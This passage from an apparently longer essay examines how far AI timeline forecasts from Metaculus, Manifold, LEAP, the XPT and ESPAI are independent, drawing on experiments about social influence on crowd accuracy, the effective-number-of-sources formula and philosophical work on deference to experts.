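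Metaculus hides the community prediction at first to avoid anchoring and, in contests, to prevent copying. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* explains that the community prediction is on average much better than most forecasters, so anyone could get decent scores by copying it and updating whenever it changes. Many tournament questions therefore start with a long hidden period, and some give that period extra weight in the scoring. If the hidden period counts for half the question, people who wait to see the community prediction can get at most half the credit for having a forecast in place. Metaculus also calculates "spot" scores, which are normally based only on the forecast someone has in place when the community prediction appears. When Metaculus launched its Quarterly Cup, it extended the hidden period on many questions to help identify exceptional forecasters.

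After the hidden period, users see the community prediction by default, although they can switch it off in their Metaculus settings. The hidden period therefore matters much more for short contest questions than for questions about AGI. In 2020, Metaculus already had a median date for AGI, so any hidden period on that question ended years ago. Almost everyone who forecasts on it today can see the current median before they answer.

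Copying the median leaves it unchanged but makes it harder for other forecasters to move. Suppose 60 of 100 forecasters enter the community prediction as their own and never update it. The other 40 could all halve their estimates and a simple median would not change. Metaculus reduces this problem by giving recent forecasts more weight, though that doesn't help if the copiers keep updating to match the median.

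On prediction markets, traders have to see the price because they pay it. They can also profit from differences between markets. Suppose one market sells a "yes" share for 30 cents and another sells a "no" share on the same question for 60 cents. A trader who buys both pays 90 cents and gets a dollar whatever happens. Buying raises the price of each share, so the gap closes, perhaps with both markets at 35%. The two markets then agree because the same people traded in both.

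This probably links markets closely on next month's AI releases and only loosely on AGI. If an AGI question takes ten years to resolve, a profit of 10 cents on 90 comes to about 1.1% a year before fees, and few traders will tie up their money for that. The trade is also risky unless both markets use the same resolution criteria. If they define AGI differently, the first could resolve "no" and the second "yes", and the trader would lose both bets.

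A trader who trusts Metaculus's community prediction can buy on Manifold whenever the price there is lower, though the profit isn't guaranteed, because Metaculus doesn't sell contracts that could offset the bet. A bot, including an AI system that reads crowd forecasts, could do the same on many questions at once.

Another kind of bot, an account called MetaculusBot, re-created Metaculus questions as markets on Manifold. Its operator chose questions by personal preference, mostly from Metaculus's effective altruism category or about the war in Ukraine. On 64 copied questions that later resolved, the two platforms' forecasts usually followed similar paths, either because traders were watching Metaculus or because both crowds were reading the same news. Metaculus had the better score on 48 of the 64, whereas the platforms would have been about equally accurate if traders had faithfully copied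 the community prediction. Some of these markets probably had only a handful of trades, so perhaps nobody bothered to correct the price.

Murphy and colleagues say that LEAP's organisers also find questions and topics on prediction platforms, among other places. This gives panelists an obvious place to look up a forecast, though they may not use it. It's hard to tell how much panelists read beyond the background information in the survey. The median superforecaster spent 90 minutes on each survey and the median expert 44, but the timer stopped whenever someone left the page to do research.

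LEAP also reports results in a form that lets panelists compare their forecasts with other people's. This can't affect anyone's first answer to a question, but it can affect the second, and the organisers planned to start repeating questions in the panel's second year, which began in mid-2026. Published results could influence answers to related questions even sooner. LEAP's superforecasters moved closer to the experts on how much AI will matter by 2040. New AI models may well have been the reason, but the superforecasters had also had months to read what the experts thought.

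ESPAI is probably the source least exposed to other forecasts. Its respondents answer separately and can't revise their answers after seeing the group's. The survey doesn't seem to show them published forecasts or ask whether they have looked any up. Some 2023 respondents had probably read the published results of the previous round. But ESPAI is more important as a source of numbers for other forecasters.

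### What XPT teams cited

Each team in the XPT had to write up the main arguments from its discussions, and these write-ups give an unusually good view of what forecasters had read. Hadshar's account of the tournament's AI forecasts, produced with the Forecasting Research Institute, quotes many of them.

For one question, forecasters estimated how likely the philosopher Nick Bostrom was to affirm by certain dates that AGI exists. One team's write-up cited Metaculus's forecasts, the latest AI Impacts survey, Ajeya Cotra and Holden Karnofsky. Cotra had written the 2020 model that uses the human brain's computing power as a benchmark, and had recently moved to earlier dates. Karnofsky's figures drew on several approaches, including expert opinion and Cotra's model. Counting these as four separate sources would therefore count Cotra's model at least twice. The same problem affects the RAND report's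 argument that surveys, markets and computing models all support the same conclusion, since people who forecast for one may have relied on the others.

On a question about the date of an advanced AI system, the same team wrote that without strong arguments to the contrary it "may be wise to defer somewhat" to Cotra, the futurist Ray Kurzweil and the Metaculus community. The team credited Metaculus users with a solid record but suggested they were underestimating how hard it is for one AI system to do many different tasks. Another team cited an argument that Metaculus was too optimistic about technology.

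At least some XPT participants knew what Metaculus and the AI researchers had forecast. It is unclear how many, because the write-ups summarise a team's discussion and don't record each member's reasons.

### Whom people defer to

Sam Clarke (2022), in *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you’re deferring to*, suspected that most people who give a date for the arrival of advanced AI take it from others instead of working it out themselves. Clarke thought that everything the community knew might come from about ten people, though that figure was an example and not a count. If people treat each other's dates as separate judgements, they will all become too confident. Clarke also worried that people who talk to each other a lot would settle on similar dates for no good reason.

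The post linked to a survey that asked people whom they deferred to most, second most and third most. In October 2022, 91 users of the EA Forum and LessWrong answered it. They named themselves and Cotra each at least twice as often as anyone else. Karnofsky and three other writers on AI risk (Daniel Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky) came next. Metaculus and the surveys of AI researchers ranked lower. The organisers also tried grouping Cotra, Karnofsky and Christiano together, because they thought some people's views depended on similar assumptions.

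These results fit Clarke's suspicion but only weakly support it. Anyone could answer, and the invitation came in a post about the dangers of unacknowledged deference, so it probably attracted people who already cared about the problem. Some respondents may have named themselves because it sounds better to have your own view. The survey also didn't ask how much weight people gave each name. It is now four years old and covers readers of two forums, who may not be typical of the people who forecast on Metaculus or answer LEAP's surveys.

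The line between deferring and thinking for yourself is also blurry. In one of Clarke's examples, someone who spends half an hour putting their own numbers into Cotra's model might reasonably name either themselves or Cotra. In the comments, Clarke said that people who accept an argument because they find it convincing aren't deferring. Another commenter doubted that deferring and being convinced are easy to separate, because the person who passes on the arguments has usually chosen which ones to mention.

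It doesn't matter much for corroboration who is right about this. If Cotra's model leaves out an important obstacle, people who find the model convincing will make the same mistake as people who copy its date, because both are using the same information.

Shared information can be correct. Another commenter remembered asking people in 2018 why they expected AI to reach a certain milestone soon. More than a dozen had said they expected it, mostly because smart people they trusted said the same. The commenter traced the belief through a couple of them to Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. Those dozen opinions may have carried little more information than one, but Hassabis turned out to be right about a year later.

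### Experiments on seeing other people's answers

It's hard to tell from published forecasts how much forecasters influence each other, because nobody knows what they would have said on their own. Experiments can measure this by hiding other people's answers from some participants.

In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues ran an experiment with 144 students in Zurich, in 12 sessions of 12. The students answered six factual questions about geography and crime, such as how many murders there were in Switzerland in 2006, and answered each one five times in a row. Between rounds, they saw the group's average on two of the questions, everyone's individual answers on two others, and nothing on the remaining two. They earned money for every estimate within 40% of the truth, and more for closer ones, so they gained nothing by agreeing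 with each other.

A few students guessed far too high, which made the ordinary average a poor summary. Switzerland has 184 people per square kilometre, but the average first guess was 2,644. Lorenz and colleagues therefore used the geometric mean, which is less sensitive to very high guesses. For this question, it was 132.

When students could see other people's answers, their estimates moved much closer together, but the group's error did not fall significantly. The truth also tended to end up near the edge of the group's range instead of the middle, and students became more confident. The result is narrower than the paper's title might suggest, because the group's estimate improved slightly. That improvement may have had little to do with good judgement, since the geometric mean of the first guesses was too low on all six questions and the inflated averages that students saw would have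 pulled later guesses upwards.

Simon Farrell, a psychologist, pointed out that the individual students had become more accurate. Rauhut, Lorenz and colleagues, in *Reply to Farrell* (2011), agreed and explained that this was to be expected. For forecasts $f_1, \dots, f_n$ with average $c$, and a true answer $T$,

$$(c - T)^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(f_i - T)^2 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(f_i - c)^2.$$

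The crowd's squared error equals the individuals' average squared error minus the spread of their forecasts. If the forecasts move closer together and the crowd's error stays the same, individuals must have become more accurate on average.

A crowd's average forecast can become less accurate even when its members' own forecasts improve. Suppose the true answer is 100 and four people forecast 60, 90, 110 and 140. They then see a published forecast of 90, and each moves halfway towards it. Their average forecast falls from 100 to 95, although their average individual error halves from 25 to 12.5.

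| | Forecasts | Average individual miss | Crowd's average | Crowd's miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 60, 90, 110, 140 | 25 | 100 | 0 |
| After | 75, 90, 100, 115 | 12.5 | 95 | 5 |

Three of the four forecasts are now closer to the truth and the fourth is no worse. But their average is less accurate, because the original errors cancelled out and every forecast now shares half the error in the published one. Asking more people wouldn't fix this. If thousands of others whose own errors cancelled out perfectly also moved halfway towards the published 90, their average would still be 95 instead of the true 100.

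*Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds* (Da and Huang, 2019) studied Estimize, a website where investors, students and others forecast companies' quarterly earnings. Users could open a page showing the current average and everyone's forecasts, and the site recorded who had viewed it. The study covered 2,147 earnings announcements between 2012 and 2015, each with at least ten forecasts. People who had viewed the page made more accurate forecasts, by up to 0.7 cents per share. But the average forecast of those who had not viewed it was more accurate than the viewers' average on 59% of announcements.

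People who know less may be more likely to look, so we can't tell from these records whether looking caused the difference. In 2015, Da and Huang worked with Estimize to hide the other forecasts from randomly chosen users. They matched each "blind" forecast with one made at about the same time by a user who could see the others. Again the blind forecasts were slightly less accurate individually, but their average was closer to the actual earnings on 62 of 103 announcements. Da and Huang report odds of less than one in 10,000 that this was chance. Counting only how often the blind average was closer gives odds of about one in 40, which is decent evidence but far from overwhelming.

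In a pilot with 13 companies, the blind users could revise their forecasts as soon as they had entered them. The average of the blind forecasts was more accurate than the average of the revised ones for ten companies, less accurate for two and equally accurate for one. For nine of the ten companies where the blind average was better, the difference was half a cent or less. For the drug company Gilead, the revised average was better by 2.9 cents, almost as much as the blind average's advantage in all ten combined. The pilot suggests that blind forecasting helps more often than it hurts, but not that it makes the typical error much smaller.

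The experiment convinced Estimize, which began hiding users' forecasts from one another in November 2015. Its average forecast had beaten Wall Street's for 57% of the companies compared before the experiment, and beat it for 64% in the year after the change. Other changes over that time may have contributed. The improvement was smaller for companies with over 30 forecasts, and could have been due to chance. Many of the AI forecasts come from larger crowds than that, so hiding forecasts may help them less.

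Estimize's users also tended to follow people whose forecasts others often viewed. When those people forecast above the current average, the final average tended to rise, yet Da and Huang did not find them more accurate than other users. If the same is true of AI forecasting, the wide readership of Cotra and Metaculus doesn't show that either is especially reliable.

Pilgrim and Becker (2024), in *Individuals, Crowds, and the Network Dynamics of Belief Accuracy*, reanalysed six experiments, including that of Lorenz and colleagues, with 2,236 trials in which a group estimated something before and after communicating. People's answers moved closer together in 90% of the trials. Pilgrim and Becker show that individuals usually become more accurate even when the crowd's average gets worse. Whether the average improves depends largely on who has influence. It tends to improve if people listen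 more to the crowd's more accurate members, and to get worse if they listen more to whoever is closest to the average. A few very influential people can also make a good average worse, even if they are more accurate than most, because a crowd's average is often more accurate than its best members.

Copying may also protect a crowd from very large errors. In *Social Learning and the Accuracy-Risk Trade-off in the Wisdom of the Crowd* (Adjodah, Leng and colleagues, 2020), 2,037 people forecast the prices of oil, gold and an American share index over seven rounds. They gave one forecast, saw a chart of other people's forecasts and recent prices, and then gave another. The forecasts that seemed to rely more on other people were less accurate on average, but their accuracy varied less from round to round. They did better in the round that ended around the Brexit vote, when markets were in turmoil.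 However, Adjodah and colleagues had to estimate how much each person relied on others, and a single turbulent round is weak evidence.

These experiments studied people within one crowd, but the same reasoning applies between sources. If Manifold's traders check Metaculus before they trade, Manifold's price will probably become more accurate but add less to what Metaculus already shows. Hiding the community prediction at first doesn't prevent influence between platforms, since new Metaculus users can still look at Manifold. Similarly, the blind users on Estimize could always see Wall Street's forecast.

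Copying loses the most information when the people who copy know something that others don't. An Estimize user who works for a company may have a good idea of its sales, and that information is lost if the user just enters the current average. Staff at AI companies can add much more to LEAP's forecasts if they answer from what they see at work rather than look up the date on Metaculus. Less would be lost on questions about the distant future, where few people have much private information.

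### Why the XPT groups stayed apart

People don't always move towards the numbers they see. The XPT's superforecasters and experts went through four stages of forecasting and discussion over four months, and still finished far apart on the chance that AI causes human extinction. According to Hadshar, the two groups disagreed more about AI than about the tournament's other subjects.

Forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive show that a published number can have little influence on other forecasters. One tournament question asked when a single AI system would be able to pass a long Turing test, answer expert questions, solve programming problems and quickly learn a classic video game. The median superforecaster said 2060 and the median expert said 2046. When the tournament ended in October 2022, Metaculus's median for AGI was 2040, 20 years earlier than the superforecasters' median, even though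 some participants had read and discussed the Metaculus forecast. The team that had suggested deferring to Metaculus thought that the Metaculus question was the harder of the two. If so, the gap would be at least as large on an identical question.

The two groups also disagreed after the tournament. In a survey that participants answered on their own between November 2022 and February 2023, the median superforecaster gave AGI a 13% chance of arriving by 2070 and the median expert gave it 25%.

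The Zurich students had little reason to trust their own guesses about Swiss crime over those of 11 other students, but XPT participants had reasons to discount what they read. Several teams noted that people had often been too optimistic about AI, and one wrote that the field lacked real experts. The students also learned the answer after five rounds, while the XPT questions would not resolve for decades.

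The Metaculus forecast may have influenced the superforecasters, although they clearly did not copy it. They might have given a date even later than 2060 if they had never seen it. Forecasters can also share an error by rejecting the same evidence. One of Clarke's commenters warned that people worried about AI risk might dismiss well-known sceptics, or even become more confident because the sceptics disagree. Superforecasters could make the opposite mistake if they all dismissed AI experts as enthusiasts.

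LEAP could directly measure how published forecasts affect its panelists' answers to AI questions. When the organisers repeat a question, they could remind only a random half of the panel of the earlier results. Some of the others would remember the results or look them up, so the difference between the two halves would probably understate the effect.

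## How much does a second source add when its errors resemble the first's?

A second forecast adds less if it tends to be wrong in the same direction as the first. How much less depends on the correlation between their errors. Under a few assumptions, a simple formula gives the amount. It is easiest to derive for numerical forecasts, such as the year AGI will arrive.

### The effective number of sources

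Suppose that $n$ people forecast that year. Each person's error is zero on average and has variance $\sigma^2$, and any two people's errors have correlation $r$. To get the variance of the error in their average forecast, we add up the $n$ individual variances and the $n(n-1)$ covariances, each equal to $r\sigma^2$, and divide by $n^2$:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar e) = \frac{n\sigma^2 + n(n-1)r\sigma^2}{n^2} = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\bigl[1+(n-1)r\bigr].$$

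If $m$ people had completely unrelated errors, the variance for their average would be $\sigma^2/m$. Setting the two variances equal gives

$$m = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}.$$

The effective number of sources is the number of independent sources that would be as informative as the correlated ones. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) derives it for sources whose errors follow a joint normal distribution.

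At an error correlation of $r = 0.2$, 60 people count as about 4.7 independent ones. Adding another 940 people would only raise this to 4.98, because the effective number can never exceed $1/r$, or 5.

We can explain the ceiling by splitting each person's error into a part $c$ that everyone shares, which accounts for a fraction $r$ of the variance, and a personal part $u_i$. Averaging cancels the personal parts but leaves $c$ unchanged. If a typical individual error (one standard deviation) is 20 years and $r = 0.2$, the typical shared error is about nine years. The crowd's average will therefore usually be off by about nine years, however many people join.

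The formula assumes that all forecasters are equally accurate, that the errors of every pair have the same correlation, and that errors are zero on average. The last assumption is less restrictive than it sounds. If we knew that forecasters were usually five years early, we could add five years, and if we suspect a bias but don't know its direction, it is part of $c$. A bigger difficulty is that AGI will arrive only once, so nobody can calculate $r$ from a long record of AGI forecasts. Here, $r$ is the share of our uncertainty about one forecaster's error that comes from things the others would get wrong too.

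The 0.2 is only illustrative and may be low. Broomell and Budescu (2009), in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, cite correlations of 0.76 to 0.97 between experts in medicine, economics and sports forecasting. If errors correlated at 0.8, no number of experts would be worth more than 1.25 independent ones.

If the second source is also less accurate, it can add nothing even when the correlation between the errors is moderate. Suppose the first source's typical error is 10 years, the second's is 20, and the correlation between their errors is 0.5. The best combination gives the second source no weight. We would get the same figures if the second forecaster copied the first and then added unrelated mistakes.

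A source can also be worth more than an independent one, if it tends to be wrong in the opposite direction. Two sources whose errors have a correlation of −0.5 are worth four independent ones. Davis-Stober, Budescu and colleagues (2014), in *When Is a Crowd Wise?*, found that the best person to add to a crowd is the one who differs most from its members, and that this can justify choosing someone less skilled. Barnett (2019), in *Belief Dependence*, describes an extreme case in which two students are each right five times in six but are never both wrong, so any answer they agree on is correct. AI researchers and superforecasters might offset each other's errors in a similar but weaker way, if researchers overrate their own field and superforecasters underrate unfamiliar technology. But their agreement would be especially valuable only if each group still thought in its own way. If they agree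 because they have talked for months, they may have lost that difference.

### Two panels of 60

The formula also works for whole panels if we treat each panel's average as one source. The errors of these averages can be much more strongly correlated than the errors of individual panelists.

Suppose two panels of 60 people share ten members, who give the same forecast to both. If everyone's errors are otherwise unrelated, the errors in the two averages have a correlation of 10/60, or about 0.17. The two panels together are then equivalent to $2/1.17$, or about 1.7, independent panels, so the second still adds most of what an independent panel would.

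Now suppose that everyone on both panels also shares a common error, so that any two people correlate at $r = 0.2$. If the panels have $n$ members each and $k$ in common, the correlation between their averages is

$$\rho = \frac{r + (1-r)\,k/n^2}{r + (1-r)/n}.$$

With no shared members, this comes to about 0.94, and with ten it is 0.95. Averaging over 60 people removes nearly all the personal error from each panel, so most of what remains is the common error, which is identical in both. The ten shared members hardly matter because they add only a little shared personal error.

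The correlation between two panels' averages is much lower if people on different panels have less in common than people on the same panel. If the errors of two members of the same panel correlate at 0.2, but those of members of different panels correlate at only 0.1, the correlation between the averages falls to about 0.47.

| Correlation between members of the same panel | Correlation between members of different panels | Shared members | Correlation between the averages | Worth in independent panels |
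|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0.17 | 1.71 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 10 | 0.95 | 1.03 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.94 | 1.03 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.47 | 1.36 |

Removing all ten duplicates therefore achieves almost nothing when the common error is this large. Halving the correlation across panels makes the second panel worth about a third of an independent one. Someone setting up a new panel may gain more from recruiting people who have different backgrounds and read different things than from checking for repeat participants.

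If a typical individual error is again 20 years and everyone shares the common error, one panel's average will typically miss by 9.2 years. Adding a second panel of 60 new people reduces this to 9.1 years. The two panels' averages will typically differ by only about three years, because the common error moves both together, so both could easily be a decade off even when they are that close. The median AGI dates from LEAP's experts and superforecasters are also about three years apart, which on its own doesn't rule out a large common error.

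A second panel adds less when both panels are bigger. If any two forecasters' errors have a correlation of $r = 0.2$, whether or not they are on the same panel, the average errors of two separate panels of ten have a correlation of 0.71, and those of two panels of 1,000 have a correlation of 0.996.

Shared members raise the correlation between panels more when the common error is small. At $r = 0.01$, ten shared members raise the correlation between two panels of 60 from 0.38 to 0.48. If the XPT and LEAP had each drawn their superforecasters at random from a pool of 200, they would share roughly 27. If errors were otherwise unrelated, that overlap would give the averages of their superforecasters a correlation of about 0.37. With a common error of $r = 0.2$, the same overlap would raise the correlation only from 0.95 to 0.97.

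The formula is for averages, but both projects report medians. A median keeps all of a common error and removes personal errors a bit less efficiently than an average does. If personal errors are normally distributed, using medians only lowers the correlation between two panels of 60 with no shared members from 0.94 to about 0.91.

### When the second source may be copying

Many forecasts concern yes-or-no claims, such as "AGI will arrive by 2040." For these we can use Bayes' rule, which multiplies the odds of a claim by the likelihood ratio of each new report. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the report is if the claim is true than if it is false.

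Suppose we give a claim a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4. A source says yes with probability 0.6 if such a claim is true and 0.2 if it is false, so its yes has a likelihood ratio of 3 and raises the odds to 3 to 4, or 43%. If a second source is just as good and its errors are independent of the first's, its yes triples the odds again, to 9 to 4, or 69%.

Now suppose that the second source copies the first half the time, at random, and otherwise makes its own judgement. Once the first has said yes, the probability that the second does too is

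$$0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.8$$

if the claim is true, and

$$0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.6$$

if it is false. The likelihood ratio of the second yes is therefore only 0.8/0.6, or 4/3. The odds go from 3 to 4 to even, a probability of 50%. If the second source always copies, its yes was certain whatever the truth, so the probability stays at 43%.

Someone who treated the half-copier as an independent source would give the claim a 69% probability when they should give it 50%. This mistake of treating reports with a shared origin as separate evidence is called correlation neglect.

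If the first source answers yes and the half-copier answers no, the half-copier can't have copied, so the no is its own judgement. It lowers the probability from 43% to 27%, just as a no from a fully independent source would. By the same reasoning, the XPT teams that read Metaculus's forecast and stayed far from it gave better evidence of independent thinking than if they had matched it. This wouldn't hold for people who disagree with Metaculus on principle, because their disagreement would also be predictable.

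Partial copying also limits what more sources can add less than a common error does. If nine sources each copy the first half the time, and all ten say yes, the probability reaches 91%, only a little more than three independent sources would achieve. But it can keep rising towards 100% as more sources agree, because some of them will have made their own judgements, with unrelated errors. A common error affects every judgement, so it keeps the probability below 100% however many sources agree.

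### Do followers add any evidence?

In the copying example, we know exactly how the second source behaves. Philosophers disagree about how far the example's conclusion applies to real people who rely on someone else's opinion.

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how someone with no knowledge of a subject can choose between rival experts, and whether it helps to count the experts on each side. If a guru's followers believe whatever the guru believes, each follower is exactly as reliable as the guru. But anyone who already knows the guru's opinion learns nothing from hearing a thousand followers repeat it.

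Goldman puts this in terms of likelihood ratios. If $X$ has said yes, a yes from $Y$ adds support only if

$$P(Y \text{ says yes} \mid X \text{ says yes, claim true}) > P(Y \text{ says yes} \mid X \text{ says yes, claim false}).$$

Goldman calls a follower a "non-discriminating reflector" if it is equally likely to agree whether the claim is true or false. Such a follower needn't agree every time. In one of Barnett's examples, a student called Chad rolls a die in a logic exam. He copies the answer of a good student called Beth unless he rolls a six, in which case he writes the opposite. Chad will be right more often than wrong, but someone who has already seen Beth's answer learns from his only whether he rolled a six. The half-copier in our example adds more than Chad because half of its answers come from its own judgement, so it is more likely to agree when the claim is true (0.8) than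 when it is false (0.6).

The philosopher Jennifer Lackey argued in 2013 that people can add evidence even when their opinion rests completely on someone else's. In her view, they must use their own judgement in relying on that person, by considering how reliable the person is, watching for reasons to doubt the claim and comparing it with what they already know. For example, a student who copies someone else's answer after checking it for mistakes gives us some reason to trust it more.

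In the copying example, suppose the second source starts from the first one's yes and checks it, never rejecting a correct yes and catching half of the incorrect ones. It then always agrees if the claim is true and agrees half the time if the claim is false, so its agreement doubles the odds that the claim is true and raises the probability from 43% to 60%.

| Second source | Chance of agreeing with a yes if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | Probability after two yeses |
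|---|---|---|---|
| Works independently | 0.6 | 0.2 | 69% |
| Checks, and catches half the errors | 1 | 0.5 | 60% |
| Copies half the time | 0.8 | 0.6 | 50% |
| Agrees 80% of the time regardless | 0.8 | 0.8 | 43% |
| Always copies | 1 | 1 | 43% |

A checker is worth more than an independent source if it catches more than two-thirds of the first source's errors. If it caught 80%, its agreement would raise the probability to 79%. So it isn't always a bad sign that one forecaster has read another's reasoning. It depends on whether the reader could have found a mistake. A forecaster who looks over someone's extrapolation of next year's benchmark scores may spot a wrong number or an outdated chart. Forecasters have much less to check an AGI date against, and two people can read the same argument carefully and both miss its flaw.

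Goldman would accept much of this. He thinks a second opinion adds support when, for example, someone listens to an expert's reasons, considers objections the expert had overlooked, finds that they fail, and only then agrees. He and Lackey both think that blind repetition is worthless and that critical agreement is worth something, so they disagree only over whether to call the critical follower dependent.

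Coady (2006), in *When experts disagree*, goes further, arguing that even followers who don't check the claim itself can add evidence. Alves and Posselt, in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, explain the argument with a weather forecast. If sensible people in a city trust one meteorologist because they know the meteorologist's record, their trust is a reason to believe the forecast, because they can judge meteorologists well even though none of them could have produced the forecast.

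Suppose the first source in the copying example is equally likely to be as good as before or to be guessing, in which case it says yes 40% of the time whatever the truth. Its yes now raises the probability that the claim is true from 20% to only 29%. A follower who hasn't looked at the claim endorses 90% of good sources and 30% of guessers, and stays silent about the rest. If the follower endorses this source and repeats its yes, the probability rises to 35%.

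So Coady is right that followers of this kind add something. But they can't raise the claim's probability above 43%, which is what it would be if we were certain that the first source was good. A thousand skilled judges of forecasters can establish that a forecaster is worth listening to, but the forecaster could still be wrong this time. These numbers also satisfy Goldman's inequality. Given a yes from the first source, the follower repeats it with probability 0.66 if the claim is true and 0.5 if it is false, because a true claim makes it more likely that the source is a good one. Goldman's formula still holds, but fewer real followers are non-discriminating than the guru example suggests.

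Barnett also distinguishes Chad's judgment that Beth is reliable from his copying of her answers. Once we know his judgment, the copying tells us nothing new. We would have the same reason to trust Beth if Chad had been ill on the day of the exam and copied nothing. Similarly, one XPT team wrote that Metaculus users had a solid record, which we can count as an informed opinion about Metaculus. If members of the team had then moved their own forecasts towards the Metaculus date, the move would have added no further evidence.

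This kind of endorsement is only as reliable as the followers' judgement. Alexandra (2014), reviewing Coady's book *What to Believe Now*, finds the argument about experts persuasive but is much less convinced by a similar argument about rumours. Coady thinks that rumours usually become more credible as they spread, because people filter out implausible ones. Alexandra objects that a group with false beliefs will find false rumours plausible if they fit those beliefs. Forecasters from one community might make the same mistake by judging each other reliable because they share the community's views.

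When it is unclear whether someone was persuaded or deferred, Barnett suggests asking how likely a good argument was to convince them, and how likely a bad one was. Suppose Cotra's model convinces 80% of the people who read it. If an equally polished model with a serious flaw would have convinced 75%, each reader's agreement has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.07. If the flawed model would have convinced 20%, the ratio is 4.

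The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that we should treat experts as independent until we have evidence to the contrary. Goldman disagreed, because people in the same field are often influenced by the same third person, even if they have never influenced each other. For AI forecasts, we have evidence against independence, since some XPT teams named the people they had read.

### Common evidence

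Sources can be dependent even if nobody copies, defers or makes a mistake. Barnett imagines millions of people who judge the sex of a chicken by the way it walks, a method that is right 90% of the time and that they all apply perfectly. If one of them says the chicken is male, we should be 90% confident that it is. Hearing the same from the rest shouldn't make us more confident, even if each of them discovered the method alone, because they were all bound to give the same answer.

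Something similar happens when forecasters all extrapolate from the same chart of AI performance. Suppose the chart points to yes in 60% of the cases where a claim is true and 20% of the cases where it is false, and that everyone reads it correctly. Each forecaster is then as reliable as the first source in the copying example. One yes raises the probability of the claim from 20% to 43%, and further yeses don't change it, because they all rest on the same evidence. Checking how the forecasters read the chart doesn't help either, since there are no mistakes to find.

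If people sometimes misread the chart, a second reader helps, but only up to a point. If each reader independently has a 10% chance of getting it the wrong way round, one yes brings the probability to only 36%. A second yes brings it to 42%, and further ones bring it closer to 43%. The second reader mostly confirms that the first read the chart correctly. Alves and Posselt describe a case from Lackey's side of the debate, in which two specialists separately read the same new book and accept its conclusion. They rightly say that this gives a novice more reason to believe the conclusion than if only one specialist had accepted it. The specialists may also know things that aren't in the book. But if they rely on the book alone, their agreement can't be better evidence than the book itself.

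An experiment at *Time* magazine shows how much shared evidence can align people's forecasts. According to Broomell and Budescu, 13 managers and sales staff estimated how many advertising pages the magazine had sold each year from 1965 to 1978, using the same five facts, such as how many pages advertisers had already committed to. The average correlation between their forecasts was 0.60. Some of that correlation arose because their forecasts tracked actual sales, so the correlation between their errors may have been different.

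Forecasts based on different facts can still be far from independent. In Broomell and Budescu's model, each expert takes a weighted average of the available facts and adds some random error, so the correlation between experts' forecasts depends heavily on the correlation between the facts. Suppose that one forecaster looks only at AI benchmark scores and another only at spending on chips, and that the two measures have a correlation of 0.7. Before any random error is added, their forecasts will also have a correlation of 0.7, even if the forecasters have never heard of each other. If both measures overstate progress, both forecasts will too.

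A very accurate forecast can also add nothing, if it only combines forecasts we already have. In another of Barnett's exam examples, Dawn looks at the answers of three friends who work independently and writes down the most common one. If each friend is right five times in six, Dawn is right 93% of the time, more often than any of them. But her answer adds nothing for someone who has already seen the other three. A forecaster who averages Metaculus, ESPAI and a prediction market is doing the same thing as Dawn. The average could well be the best single number to look up, but a reader who lists it as a fourth source alongside the other three is counting the same forecasts twice.

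Most pairs of AI forecasters probably share some but not all of their evidence. Suppose two people each base a forecast on ten equally informative facts, eight of which they share. Their errors have a correlation of 0.8, so by Clemen and Winkler's formula the two forecasts are worth 1.11 independent forecasts, or about 11 facts. Together the forecasters know 12 facts, but averaging their forecasts loses some of that information because it gives each private fact half the weight of a shared one. To recover it, they would have to tell each other their private facts and forecast again.

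## Have the sources been wrong together?

It is too early to tell from AGI forecasts how closely the sources' errors are related, but many shorter-term questions about AI have resolved. Sources were wrong together on some of them, although errors can easily look strongly correlated when they aren't.

### Why unrelated forecasts seem to share errors

Suppose two people forecast the same series of yes-or-no events. Write $p_A$ and $p_B$ for their probabilities and $o$ for the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Their errors are

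$$e_A = p_A - o \quad\text{and}\quad e_B = p_B - o.$$

Both errors include the same outcome, $o$. If the forecasts are 30% and 40% and the event happens, the errors are −0.7 and −0.6. If it doesn't happen, they are 0.3 and 0.4. The errors therefore move together even if the two forecasters have nothing in common.

This effect can be very large. Suppose both people pick their probabilities at random, with no connection to each other or to the events. The outcome is then the only thing their errors share, and the correlation is

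$$\operatorname{Corr}(e_A, e_B) = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(o)}{\operatorname{Var}(o) + \operatorname{Var}(p)}.$$

For events with even odds, $\operatorname{Var}(o)$ is 0.25. If the random probabilities have a standard deviation of 0.2, $\operatorname{Var}(p)$ is 0.04 and the correlation is 0.25/0.29, or about 0.86. With this correlation, the formula for the effective number of sources gives only 1.07 independent forecasters, although the two people share no information and neither has influenced the other.

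A better test is to measure the correlation between errors separately for events that happened and events that didn't. All the events in each group have the same outcome, so the errors correlate only if the forecasts do. For the two people guessing at random, the correlation would be about zero in both groups. This test also fits the definition of independence, which is that errors are unrelated once the truth is fixed.

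A simpler test is to count the misses that two sources share. Suppose that 100 events happened and that each source had given 30 of them less than a 50% chance. If their misses were unrelated, we would expect the sources to share about nine. If they shared 25, they would probably have a lot of information or assumptions in common.

Sources can also miss the same events because some events are harder to foresee than others. Suppose two sources each miss 10% of the easy events and 50% of the hard ones, and that half of the 100 events are hard. Each source still misses 30, but we would now expect 13 shared misses even if the forecasters never read the same things. It helps to check whether a simple rule, such as assuming that the recent trend continues, also failed on the same questions. If it did, the questions were probably hard for everyone.

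Numerical questions have the same problem. When AI improves unusually quickly, all the forecasts based on ordinary progress will be too low. To find a lasting bias, we need many questions whose answers depend on different things.

Nobody seems to have run a test of this kind across the main sources of AI forecasts. Most published track records report average accuracy, or whether forecasts were too high or too low.

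### Early forecasts of AI progress

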